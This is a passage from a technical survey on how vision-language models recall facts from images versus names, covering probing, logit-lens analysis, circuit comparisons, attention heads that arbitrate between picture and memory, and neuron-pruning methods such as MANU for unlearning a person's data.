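To test this, Venhoff and colleagues gave each of three LLaVA models 100 questions that its text backbone had answered correctly and it had not. They copied the backbone's MLP outputs at the entity's name tokens into LLaVA's early layers. An image question has no name tokens to copy into, so they used gradients to choose the position where the copied values would most favour the backbone's answer. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average. Copying to random positions recovered 16%, and back-patching the visual tokens recovered 13%.

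The 35% shows that LLaVA can use these MLP outputs when it receives them, but not that it could have produced them if it had identified the subject earlier, because the copied values may contain the fact. The procedure also used the backbone's answer to choose the position, and the reported figures come from the range of layers that worked best. Back-patching tests more directly whether LLaVA identifies the subject too late, since it gives the early layers LLaVA's own later representation of the picture. It did no better than copying to random positions. This may be because LLaVA's image vectors point in very different directions from its word vectors, so the early MLP blocks may be unable to use them whenever they arrive.

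The other remedy needs no access to the model's internals. Venhoff and colleagues prompted the models to describe the image, identify the entity and summarise facts about it before answering. They gave the text models a similar prompt. The table shows accuracy for eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Name | Image | Name, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
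| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

When the models reasoned in writing, the gap vanished or nearly vanished in the two Pixtral models and GPT-4o, and it halved in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The two-hop explanation predicts this, because once a model has written the entity's name, the name is ordinary text that the model can use from the first layer when generating the next words. But the gap stayed at 18 points in LLaVA-MORE-8B and grew from 11 to 17 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose answers became less structured. Reasoning therefore didn't help two of the models whose errors the explanation is meant to cover, possibly because they reason poorly in writing.

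### Errors that begin with the wrong entity

Newer models write out their reasoning by default, often for thousands of tokens. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, studied four of them: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They used the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, which refer to an entity only through its picture, and kept questions about entities that a model failed to recognise. A separate language model read every wrong answer along with its reasoning and judged which entity the answering model had settled on.

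On average, 76.3% of the models' wrong answers came from mistaking the pictured entity for another. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Roughly 65% of all the errors therefore occurred because the model misrecognised the picture, even though it could answer correctly when given the name.

This is compatible with the paired studies, which locate the failure after recognition, because those studies discard the questions on which recognition fails. Both findings can be true of a single model, as in this invented example. A model gets 100 image questions. It misrecognises 50 of the entities and answers all 50 of those questions wrongly. Of the other 50, it answers 25 correctly from the picture but could answer 40 from the name. Across all 100 questions, recognition failures account for 50 of the 75 errors,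 or 67%. On the 50 questions that the paired studies would keep, the model scores 80% from names and 50% from pictures, a 30-point gap that arises after recognition.

Min and colleagues also tested different models, successors of the Qwen and Gemma models in which Venhoff and colleagues had found little or no gap. Written reasoning should reduce the gap further, because a model that has written "Saint Peter" can recall facts from the name instead of directly from the image. If the name is wrong, though, the reasoning continues from the wrong entity, so recognition failures should make up a larger share of the remaining errors in models that reason in writing.

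How researchers test recognition matters too. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted the answers of Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to 4,863 PopVQA questions. They counted an entity as recognised if the model said yes to a question such as "Is this Mukden Palace?" and no to the same question with three other names. The ranges cover the four models:

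| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 9.2–22.7% |
| Entity recognised, answer wrong until the question names it | 14.4–21.0% |
| Entity recognised, answer wrong even when the question names it | 36.8–37.7% |

The best model answered 34.9% of the questions correctly, so recognition failures can account for at most about a third of any model's errors here, far below Min and colleagues' 76.3%. But confirming a name is easier than producing one. A model that would have called the building the Forbidden City on its own might still say yes when asked whether it is Mukden Palace. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their check with too coarse an idea of the entity to answer a factual question. The largest group in their data consists of facts that the models could not give even with the name, a third source of error that the other two studies cover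 less.

Larger models may not solve the recognition problem by themselves. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), scaling Gemma 3 from 4 to 27 billion parameters improved its ability to describe cultural concepts from text by about 29 points, but its ability to recognise them by only 11. Scaling Qwen3-VL from 4 to 32 billion parameters improved description by 21 points and recognition by less than 2. Whether a model could describe a concept correlated only weakly with whether it could recognise it (0.16 to 0.37).

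### One store reached late

These results are consistent with a single store of facts that the model reaches more slowly and less reliably from an image than from a name. They don't establish this, because a model with a separate, smaller store for images would also answer fewer questions from pictures. However, the gap gives no reason to assume a second store, since text-only models fail in much the same way. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language models often retrieve the intermediate entity of a two-hop question correctly and then don't use it in higher layers. In those models, both hops depend on textual knowledge.

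If image questions bypass the early MLP blocks, the 19% that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers correctly in Venhoff and colleagues' test are harder to explain than the failures. Perhaps the model sometimes identifies the subject of the image early enough to use those blocks. Or perhaps later layers hold some of the same facts, in which case the image and text routes share only some of the stored facts.

If the store is shared, blocking recognition of Clara Schaefer's portrait would hide the facts about her without removing them. The model should still give them if the user adds her name to a question about the portrait, so a test that used only image questions would wrongly count them as erased. Min and colleagues studied a naturally occurring version of this case, in which models failed to recognize the picture and missed the facts, but recalled most of them when given the name.

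### Where the appearance is stored

The paired design is much less informative about where a model stores what Clara looks like. A correct answer to "Who is this?" depends on the vision encoder, the projector and the backbone working together, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with fixed vectors, the projector's output was enough to name many entities, but the backbone still had to turn that output into a name.

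Min and colleagues also show that recognition depends partly on the backbone. They trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B to name entities, rewarding them for mentioning distinctive visual details, and kept the vision encoder frozen. Recognition of entities not in the training data improved by 1.9 and 2.1 points. Accuracy on factual questions rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training included no such questions.

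In one example from Min and colleagues, the model identifies a bearded man as Saint Peter from the two keys beside him, which are the saint's traditional attribute. It could have learned this fact entirely from text. When they inserted a clue of this kind into the reasoning just before a wrong guess, accuracy rose by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the image. For these models, recognising a picture can involve textual knowledge, so editing the backbone's facts might also affect recognition.

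The filter also wrongly equates recognising an entity with naming it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tests whether models can match the same object, shape or face across two images. The models did much better when the target had a name they had learned, even though their internal representations contained enough information to match unnamed targets. Teaching them arbitrary names for unfamiliar targets made those targets easier to tell apart inside the language model. A model could therefore have a detailed representation of Clara's face but fail to name her, and the paired design would discard her as unrecognised.

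## Probes and circuit comparisons

The paired questions show that a model can recognise a picture and still fail to recall what it knows about the subject, but they don't show which of the model's internal steps differ when it is given a picture instead of a name. Researchers have studied those steps by reading information out of the model's internal values and by comparing the components it uses for the same task in image and text form.

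### Translating a vector into words

A linear probe tests whether a vector contains a particular piece of information in a simple form. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the vector *h* at some token and layer contains the information that the person in a picture wears glasses. The researcher collects vectors from many pictures, labels each picture, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

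*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for people with glasses and close to 0 for everyone else. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new pictures, the vectors contain the information.

The logit lens needs no training. At the end of a normal run, the backbone multiplies the last token's final vector by a matrix, *W*<sub>U</sub>, to get one logit for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer:

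logits = *h* *W*<sub>U</sub>

The word with the highest logit is only a rough translation of the vector, because the model learned *W*<sub>U</sub> for vectors from the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. The projector's output did not decode into meaningful words, but in later layers the visual tokens increasingly decoded into words for what the picture showed. LLaVA's training had not explicitly taught the backbone to do this.

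Neo and colleagues tested which visual tokens hold the information about an object. In 4,318 photographs, each containing a small object, they replaced some visual tokens with an average image vector and checked whether the model could still identify the object. Replacing the tokens that covered the object, about 13 of the 576, removed the object from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well, 33 in total, raised this to 72%. Information about an object therefore stays close to the object's position in the picture but spreads to neighbouring tokens. By blocking attention, they also found that information about the object's identity reaches the last token in the middle to late layers, which agrees with the causal traces.

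Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with another measure in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They gave a model a picture and, separately, a text with the same content, then compared the direction of each visual token's vector with that of its closest match in the text. The similarity rose with depth in Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B, but much of the rise came after the question tokens had taken in information from the picture. In Gemma-3-12B the similarity was high through most layers, which fits the success of Venhoff and colleagues' probes in Gemma's early layers.

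### Questions that change the image vectors

Unlike LLaVA, some newer models also accept the question before the picture, so their visual tokens can depend on the question. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) uses this order to test whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B represent the same picture differently when the question changes.

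They gave the models questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?", each followed by a simple picture of coloured shapes. They then trained a probe on each shape's visual tokens to predict whether the question was about that shape. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy started near chance (50%) and peaked in the middle to late layers. When they removed the question or replaced it with a description of the shapes, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The probe therefore relied on information that the question had added to the visual tokens.

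Song and colleagues also found that an instruction to focus on shape strengthened each object's shape information in the vectors relative to a plain description, and an instruction to focus on colour did the same for colour. In models that accept text first, the image vectors therefore depend on the text as well as the picture. A test of whether an edited model still recognises Clara might give different results depending on whether the question comes before or after her portrait.

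### Information that the model does not use

A successful probe shows that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. The vector at one token has thousands of dimensions, and later layers may use only some of them. A probe might find the colour of Clara's jacket in the visual tokens while the model is answering a question about her profession, but removing that information would probably leave the answer unchanged.

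Song and colleagues therefore followed their probes with an intervention. They took a shape's average vector when the question was about that shape, subtracted its average vector when the question was about something else, and added the difference to the vectors of other shapes. In one example, the model had to count the green shapes in a picture that contained only one. After they added the difference to the vector of a blue cross, the model answered "2". These interventions changed about 60% of the counting answers and nearly all the answers in the other tasks, and they worked better than adding a random vector of the same size. The results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's accuracy alone.

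If a probe can still identify Clara's face in the visual tokens after erasure, some information about her appearance remains, but the model may no longer be able to name her. Erasure can also look complete when it isn't, because information may remain in a form that a linear probe or the logit lens cannot detect.

### Building a circuit for each kind of input

A circuit is a small set of components that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. Nikankin and colleagues built separate circuits for image and text versions of five tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object at a given position, judging whether a scene was happy or sad, and recalling facts. In the factual recall task, a text prompt might be "Consider Dennis Rodman. What sport does this athlete play?" The image version replaced the name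 with a photograph, and the team removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball.

Each component in these circuits is an attention head or an MLP neuron at a particular token position. Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt with another that had a different answer, such as one about a tennis player. They used attribution patching, the same gradient-based shortcut as Venhoff and colleagues, to estimate how much the preference for "basketball" over "tennis" would change if a component took its value from the other prompt. They averaged each component's scores over a task's prompts and kept the highest-scoring components.

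They then checked each circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference that the circuit preserves. They gave every component outside the circuit its value from the other prompt and measured the logit difference between the two answers, *LD*:

*F* = (*LD*<sub>circuit</sub> − *LD*<sub>none</sub>) / (*LD*<sub>full</sub> − *LD*<sub>none</sub>)

*LD*<sub>full</sub> comes from the intact model, and *LD*<sub>none</sub> comes from a run in which every component takes its value from the other prompt. Suppose the intact model favours "basketball" by 4, the fully altered model favours "tennis" by 4, and the circuit favours "basketball" by 2.4. Faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 80%. For each task, Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit that exceeded 80%. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, partly because an image occupies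 more positions.

### Different components with interchangeable work

Nikankin and colleagues split every circuit by token position. The data positions hold the picture or the text that replaces it, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the answer appears. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both, divided by the number in either. They then rescaled it so that two random circuits of the same sizes would score 0% and identical circuits 100%.

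Overlap alone can't show whether two circuits function differently, so they also swapped components between the circuits. For example, on a text prompt, they kept the text circuit's data and generation components but replaced its components at the query positions with the image circuit's. They compared the resulting faithfulness with that of random components.

| Positions | Content in a factual question | Average overlap | Result of the swap |
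|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A name or a photograph | Near 0 | No better than random components |
| Query | The words of the question | 12% | Little loss of faithfulness |
| Generation | The last token | 38% | Little loss of faithfulness |

The data components perform different functions for images and text. At the query positions, the two circuits consist mostly of different components, but either set can replace the other. Nikankin and colleagues call this a form of redundancy. If an editor disabled only the image circuit's query components, other components might therefore take over their function.

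The overlap figures depend on the selection rule. If two neurons have similar functions, a small difference in their scores can put one in the image circuit and the other in the text circuit, even if both contribute to both tasks. The two versions of the factual task also used partly different entities. The text prompts required names of uniform length, which left 416 to 454 text prompts, compared with 1,265 image prompts.

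This mismatch also affects the accuracy figures. Gemma-3-12B correctly answered 80.7% of the factual text prompts and 66.5% of the image prompts. Venhoff and colleagues excluded misidentified pictures and found no gap for the same model, so recognition errors could account for some of the difference.

### Feeding later image vectors into earlier layers

Since visual tokens resemble text more closely in later layers, Nikankin and colleagues tried back-patching, which copies the tokens' later-layer representations into earlier layers. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. It also raised accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

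The gains were much smaller for factual recall:

| Model | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Gain from back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 points |

These gains close only about 6% of the gap in Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, and 13% in Gemma. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the best combination of layers for each task, which tends to inflate small gains. As a control, they back-patched text prompts, whose vectors already resemble text. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma, the text prompts gained more than the image prompts in over half of the layer combinations. The small improvement may therefore come from additional processing rather than from more word-like image vectors.

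Back-patching did little for factual questions in Venhoff and colleagues' LLaVA experiment too. Making image vectors more word-like seems to help a model count objects or judge a scene more than recall a fact. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that factual questions may need better processing at the query positions, where the model has to combine the entity with the fact requested.

### When the picture contradicts memory

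Pictures that contradict common knowledge can show whether a model relies on the picture or on what it learned in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, built the WHOOPS-AHA! set from 500 implausible scenes in an earlier dataset. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With it, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. The remembered word scored higher than the word from the picture in only 27% of 436 examples. Gemma-3-12B followed the picture even more often.

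Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens on each component's output at the last token to see which word it favoured. Attention blocks tended to favour the picture, while MLP blocks tended to favour memory. A small number of attention heads, mostly in the last layers, had the strongest preferences. They selected the 20 heads that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured memory, out of 1,024 in LLaVA-NeXT and 768 in Gemma. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads directed 61% of their attention to visual tokens, compared with 29% for the memory heads.

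To test whether these heads affect the answer, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the picture heads' attention to visual tokens by 1 − λ and the memory heads' attention to text by 1 + λ. This raised the share of examples in which the remembered word won from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT, and to 83% in Gemma. Reversing the intervention in LLaVA-NeXT reduced the share to 16%. Changing 100 random heads or the last three MLP blocks had little effect.

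The heads clearly influence the result, but the intervention is drastic. Ortu and colleagues allowed λ to reach 3, which multiplies the picture heads' attention to the image by −2, so the heads subtract visual information instead of adding less of it. At that setting, the remembered word's average rank among all possible next words fell from 3rd to 31st in LLaVA-NeXT. "Moon" can therefore rank above "sun" even when the model is unlikely to write either.

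In a separate control with a milder setting, Ortu and colleagues removed all of the picture heads' attention to the image and asked the models whether particular objects were present in ordinary photographs. Accuracy stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma, so the models didn't need these heads for basic object recognition.

### Heads that let memory override the picture

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models by keeping the picture fixed and changing the question. Shown a blue strawberry, a model should answer "blue" to "What color is this strawberry here?" and "red" to "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models were good at reporting the visible colour, but when asked for the usual colour, they gave it in only 17.7% to 55.7% of cases where the picture contradicted it.

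The rest of the analysis covers only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, 73 to 212 per model. Lietzow and colleagues copied the output of each attention head at the last token from one question's run into the other's. They found 8 to 24 heads in each model whose copied output moved the answer towards that of the run it came from, mostly in the second half of the layers. (Their headline figure of 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads also includes heads that pushed the answer the opposite way.) They then set the outputs of all the selected heads to zero and counted how often the answer flipped to the competing colour.

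The two questions use different words, so the selected heads might respond to "usually" and "here" and have little to do with the source of the colour. To check this, Lietzow and colleagues selected heads again by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped after they removed the heads each method selected.

| Model | Heads selected by question | Usual colour flipped | Visible colour flipped | Usual colour flipped, heads selected by picture | Visible colour flipped, heads selected by picture |
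|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

After the heads selected by question were removed, the models mostly reported the visible colour, whichever question they received. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that vision-language models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. They consider the check consistent with this conclusion, because no set of heads flipped visible-colour answers as often as the original heads flipped usual-colour answers.

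However, the check weakens the conclusion. In both Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads selected by picture mattered more for the visible colour than for the usual one, so answers from the picture also depend on particular heads, though less heavily. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original difference may come from how the model handles the two questions, and they propose varying the question and the picture together to separate the effects.

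The heads are at least not specific to colours. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the selection on scenes such as a snowplow clearing sand and found most of the same heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 2 10B. Removing the newly selected heads flipped 38% to 59% of answers based on memory and 4% to 14% of answers based on the picture. There were only 17 to 33 usable examples per model, and the difference between the two rates wasn't statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

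These experiments also show that the logit lens can miss heads that matter. For a few late heads, it ranked the visible colour among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. For most of the other selected heads, it showed almost no sign of either colour, although Lietzow and colleagues found that removing them mattered. They call these routing heads because the heads seem to control which information reaches the later heads that write the answer. Ortu and colleagues chose their heads with the logit lens, so their method would tend to miss routing heads.

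The result suggests that an edit could appear to erase knowledge without removing it. Disabling these heads makes a model output that strawberries are blue when given a picture of a blue one, but its stored knowledge that they are red may be intact, and a text question without a picture could still retrieve it.

### Models trained on images and text together

The models discussed so far in this section combine a pretrained vision encoder with a language backbone. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares four models of this general type (LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U) with two native models, Chameleon and Emu3. The native models were trained on images and text from the start and can generate both.

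Image and text vectors remained separate throughout the native models. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between them stayed below 0.10, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. In Emu3, it fell from about 0.2 to 0. In LLaVA, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5, consistent with the logit-lens evidence that its visual tokens become more word-like. Clustering the vectors produced only all-image or all-text clusters in the native models, but mixed clusters appeared in later layers of the other models.

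The native models also pass visual information to the text through a much narrower channel, a special token that marks the end of the image. In Emu3 this token received more than 30% to 40% of the text's attention to the image after layer 10, compared with less than 10% in LLaVA's later layers. It also held information about what the picture showed. Serra and colleagues measured this by counting how many of each picture's 30 nearest neighbours by vector showed the same kind of animal. The share exceeded 40% in Chameleon-7B and 25% in Emu3. In LLaVA it fell below 10% in the later layers, while the share for ordinary visual tokens stayed above 40%.

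In Chameleon, the last visual token before the end-of-image token received 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image in the middle and final layers, yet it held almost no information about the animal, so attention alone would have been misleading. When Serra and colleagues blocked the text from attending to the end-of-image token, the native models did much worse at classifying pictures, answering questions and writing captions. Blocking that token did more damage than blocking all the other image tokens. In the comparison models, the information reached the text through many visual tokens.

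It isn't clear which part of native training causes the single-token channel. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images but don't have the channel, so image generation alone is not enough. Chameleon and Emu3 also convert pictures into a fixed set of discrete codes and have no encoder trained to match images with captions, and either difference could contribute.

Training on both images and text doesn't by itself produce a shared circuit either. Gemma 3 uses a separate vision encoder, but its backbone learned from images during its original training. Nikankin and colleagues still found largely different circuits in it for pictures and text. Attention heads can also behave differently in models with similar designs. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiments, the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT shifted their attention between the picture and the text depending on the question. PaliGemma's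 selected heads attended to the picture about equally in both cases but extracted different information from it.

In a native model, the end-of-image token summarises the whole picture, so blocking it to remove visual knowledge of Clara would affect all kinds of answers about images, not just those about her. A selective edit would have to change only what the token contains when she appears. In LLaVA, the same edit would have to change information spread over many visual tokens.

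### Separate routes to the answer

In the models that Nikankin and colleagues tested, visual and textual processing are most clearly separate at the tokens for the picture or the name itself. At the question tokens, the models use mostly different components for the two inputs, but those components can perform the same function. The overlap is greatest at the last token. The two kinds of processing thus seem to converge as the model produces its answer, though the Narrow Gate results suggest that they stay further apart in some native models.

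Separate visual and textual routes could still draw on the same store of facts. Suppose the model uses one group of MLP neurons to retrieve Clara's profession, whether it sees her face or reads her name, and those neurons hardly matter for anyone else. Nikankin and colleagues average each component's score over hundreds of people and landmarks, so neurons like these would score low and probably stay out of both circuits. The measured overlap could then be close to zero even if the model stored every fact only once. A large overlap wouldn't prove that the store was shared either, because both routes might use the same components to write "basketball" after retrieving it from different places.

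The near-zero overlap at the data positions bears most directly on how the model stores facts. In text models, causal tracing suggests that MLP blocks recall facts at the entity's name, which is one of the data positions. If the model doesn't use the same components there for pictures, it may recall the fact later, at the question or the last token, from weights that text questions also use, or it may have a second record for images. Circuits averaged over many entities cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Distinguishing them would require comparing the components that matter for one fact about one person, asked once with the portrait and once with the name.

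## Neurons that respond to images or to text

A developer who wants to erase only Clara Schaefer's data needs to find the neurons that matter specifically for her. One way to look for them that takes little compute is to record how strongly each neuron activates on questions about her and compare that with its activation on questions about other people.

### From concept neurons to modality-specific neurons

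Interest in such neurons began with CLIP, whose vision encoder LLaVA uses. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues described CLIP neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. One activates for Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". But the word is presented as an image, so the finding doesn't show that pictures and typed names activate the same neurons.

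In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann and colleagues connected a vision encoder to a language model that had learned only from text. They trained only the linear layer between the two. Some of the language model's MLP neurons turned visual information into related words, which shows that neurons formed by text alone can also process images.

Other researchers looked for neurons that hold particular facts. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that disabling these "knowledge neurons" makes a text model much worse at giving the corresponding facts. It also describes work on multilingual models that distinguishes neurons holding knowledge shared across several languages from neurons tied to one language. If a vision-language model has one store of facts, it should similarly have neurons that are shared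 between pictures and names.

*MMNeuron* (2024) extended the idea of language-specific neurons to subject domains in vision-language models. *MINER* (2024) looked for modality-specific neurons, which matter mainly for one type of input, such as images, text or audio. It selected 2% of the neurons in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio, set their outputs to zero and measured the effect on performance. Image questions also contain text, so *MINER* used fixed prompts to limit the text's influence. It disabled the selected neurons for all types of input at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a drop in performance on image questions comes from the image or the text.

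### How MANU scores a neuron

Liu and colleagues used differences between image and text activations to erase knowledge. Their method, MANU (Modality-Aware Neuron Unlearning), scores neurons in the MLP blocks of both the language backbone and the vision encoder. It gives each neuron four scores:

*I*<sub>abs</sub> = |*A*<sub>image</sub> − *A*<sub>text</sub>| / (*A*<sub>image</sub> + *A*<sub>text</sub>)

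*I*<sub>freq</sub> = |*N*<sub>image</sub> − *N*<sub>text</sub>| / (*N*<sub>image</sub> + *N*<sub>text</sub>)

*I*<sub>var</sub> = √(*V*<sub>image</sub> + *V*<sub>text</sub>)

*I*<sub>rms</sub> = √(|*Q*<sub>image</sub> − *Q*<sub>text</sub>| / (*Q*<sub>image</sub> + *Q*<sub>text</sub>))

*A* is the neuron's average absolute activation. *N* is the number of questions on which the absolute activation exceeds a threshold, *V* is the variance of the absolute activations, and *Q* is the sum of the squared activations. The subscripts show whether the values come from image questions or text questions. Each denominator includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.

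Suppose a neuron has activations of 1.0 and −0.8 on two image questions about Clara, and 0.4 and −0.2 on two text questions. *A*<sub>image</sub> is then 0.9 and *A*<sub>text</sub> is 0.3, so the absolute score is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the frequency score is 1, because the magnitude of the activation exceeds the threshold on both image questions and neither text question. The variance score is 0.14 and the root-mean-square score is 0.88. MANU adds the four scores, for a total of about 2.5.

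MANU calculates this total separately on the forget set and the retain set, then divides one by the other:

*S* = *I*(forget set) / *I*(retain set)

If the neuron's total on the retain set were 0.5, *S* would be about 5. The ratio should screen out neurons that respond to any portrait, because their totals would be similar on both sets. MANU ranks all neurons by *S* and sets the weights of the highest-ranked ones (the top 2% in the main experiments) to zero, with no further training.

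### Differences without a direction

The absolute, frequency and root-mean-square scores all measure the size of the difference between image and text activity, and discard its direction. These invented neurons show the effect on the absolute score:

| Neuron | Average size on image questions | Average size on text questions | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More active on images | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
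| More active on text | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Barely active | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Strongly active on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A high score therefore doesn't indicate whether a neuron serves images or text, and neither does a high variance score. The variance score can be just as high for a neuron whose activity varies equally on both inputs, although Liu and colleagues interpret a large value as a sign that the neuron plays distinct roles for the two.

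The missing direction matters less to Liu and colleagues, who want to erase both kinds of knowledge. But a developer who wanted to remove only the model's ability to recognize Clara's face couldn't use these scores to choose neurons. Removing the absolute-value bars would restore the direction in the first two scores.

*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that does distinguish a preference for images from a preference for text. The score is a neuron's average activity on image questions about the targets, divided by the sum of its averages on the other three kinds of question. If a neuron averages 0.9 on image questions about the targets, 0.3 on text questions about them, and 0.4 and 0.2 on image and text questions about everyone else, it scores 0.9 / (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 1. Swapping the two values for the targets reduces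 the score to 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2.

MANU's formulas cause other problems too. If the model has one store of facts, a neuron that helps recall Clara's profession should activate for both her portrait and her name. Three of its four scores would then be close to zero, like those of the last neuron in the table. In the retain set, equal activity has the opposite effect. If a neuron responds strongly and equally to pictures and names of other people, the denominator of *S* is small, which raises *S* and makes MANU more likely to remove the neuron. The variance score may offset this because it has no upper limit, while the other three cannot exceed 1, so it could dominate the total for neurons with large activations.

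The variance score is almost the only one that matters for neurons in the vision encoder. Text questions never reach the encoder, so if their activations count as zero, the other three scores are about 1 for every active neuron, on both the forget and retain sets.

### Pruned models on image and text questions

With 10% of the invented people in the forget set, MANU changed multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over image and text questions, as follows:

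| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Idefics2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Target people | 49.2% → 38.4% | 54.5% → 37.0% |
| Other invented people | 46.7% → 44.9% | 47.5% → 43.1% |
| Celebrities | 51.8% → 48.0% | 52.8% → 49.3% |

These averages suggest fairly selective erasure, but the selectivity depends on pruning very few neurons. Pruning 10% of LLaVA's neurons instead of 2% lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the targets, to 34.8%, and by 10.7 points on the other invented people, to 34.2%.

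Some of the published figures also look unreliable. With a 5% forget set, LLaVA and Idefics2 have the same reported accuracy on the other invented people both before erasure (46.11%) and after gradient ascent (39.09%). Two different models are unlikely to match to two decimal places twice, so at least one table probably contains a copying error.

When Liu and colleagues plotted the two types of question separately for LLaVA, gradient ascent mainly reduced accuracy on image questions, while MANU reduced both more evenly. Later runs by other researchers give exact figures for each type, though not for Idefics2. Wang and colleagues ran MANU on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table shows accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, in per cent:

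| Model | Run by | Targets, image | Targets, text | Others, image | Others, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | 45.8 → 41.6 | 38.4 → 33.6 | 45.2 → 43.2 | 37.5 → 32.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Li and colleagues | 56.8 → 56.0 | 50.4 → 48.8 | 51.6 → 52.1 | 52.6 → 52.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Wang and colleagues | 55.2 → 43.2 | 55.0 → 47.2 | 56.0 → 43.2 | 58.6 → 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Li and colleagues | 39.2 → 36.0 | 49.6 → 30.8 | 37.7 → 34.5 | 47.2 → 34.7 |

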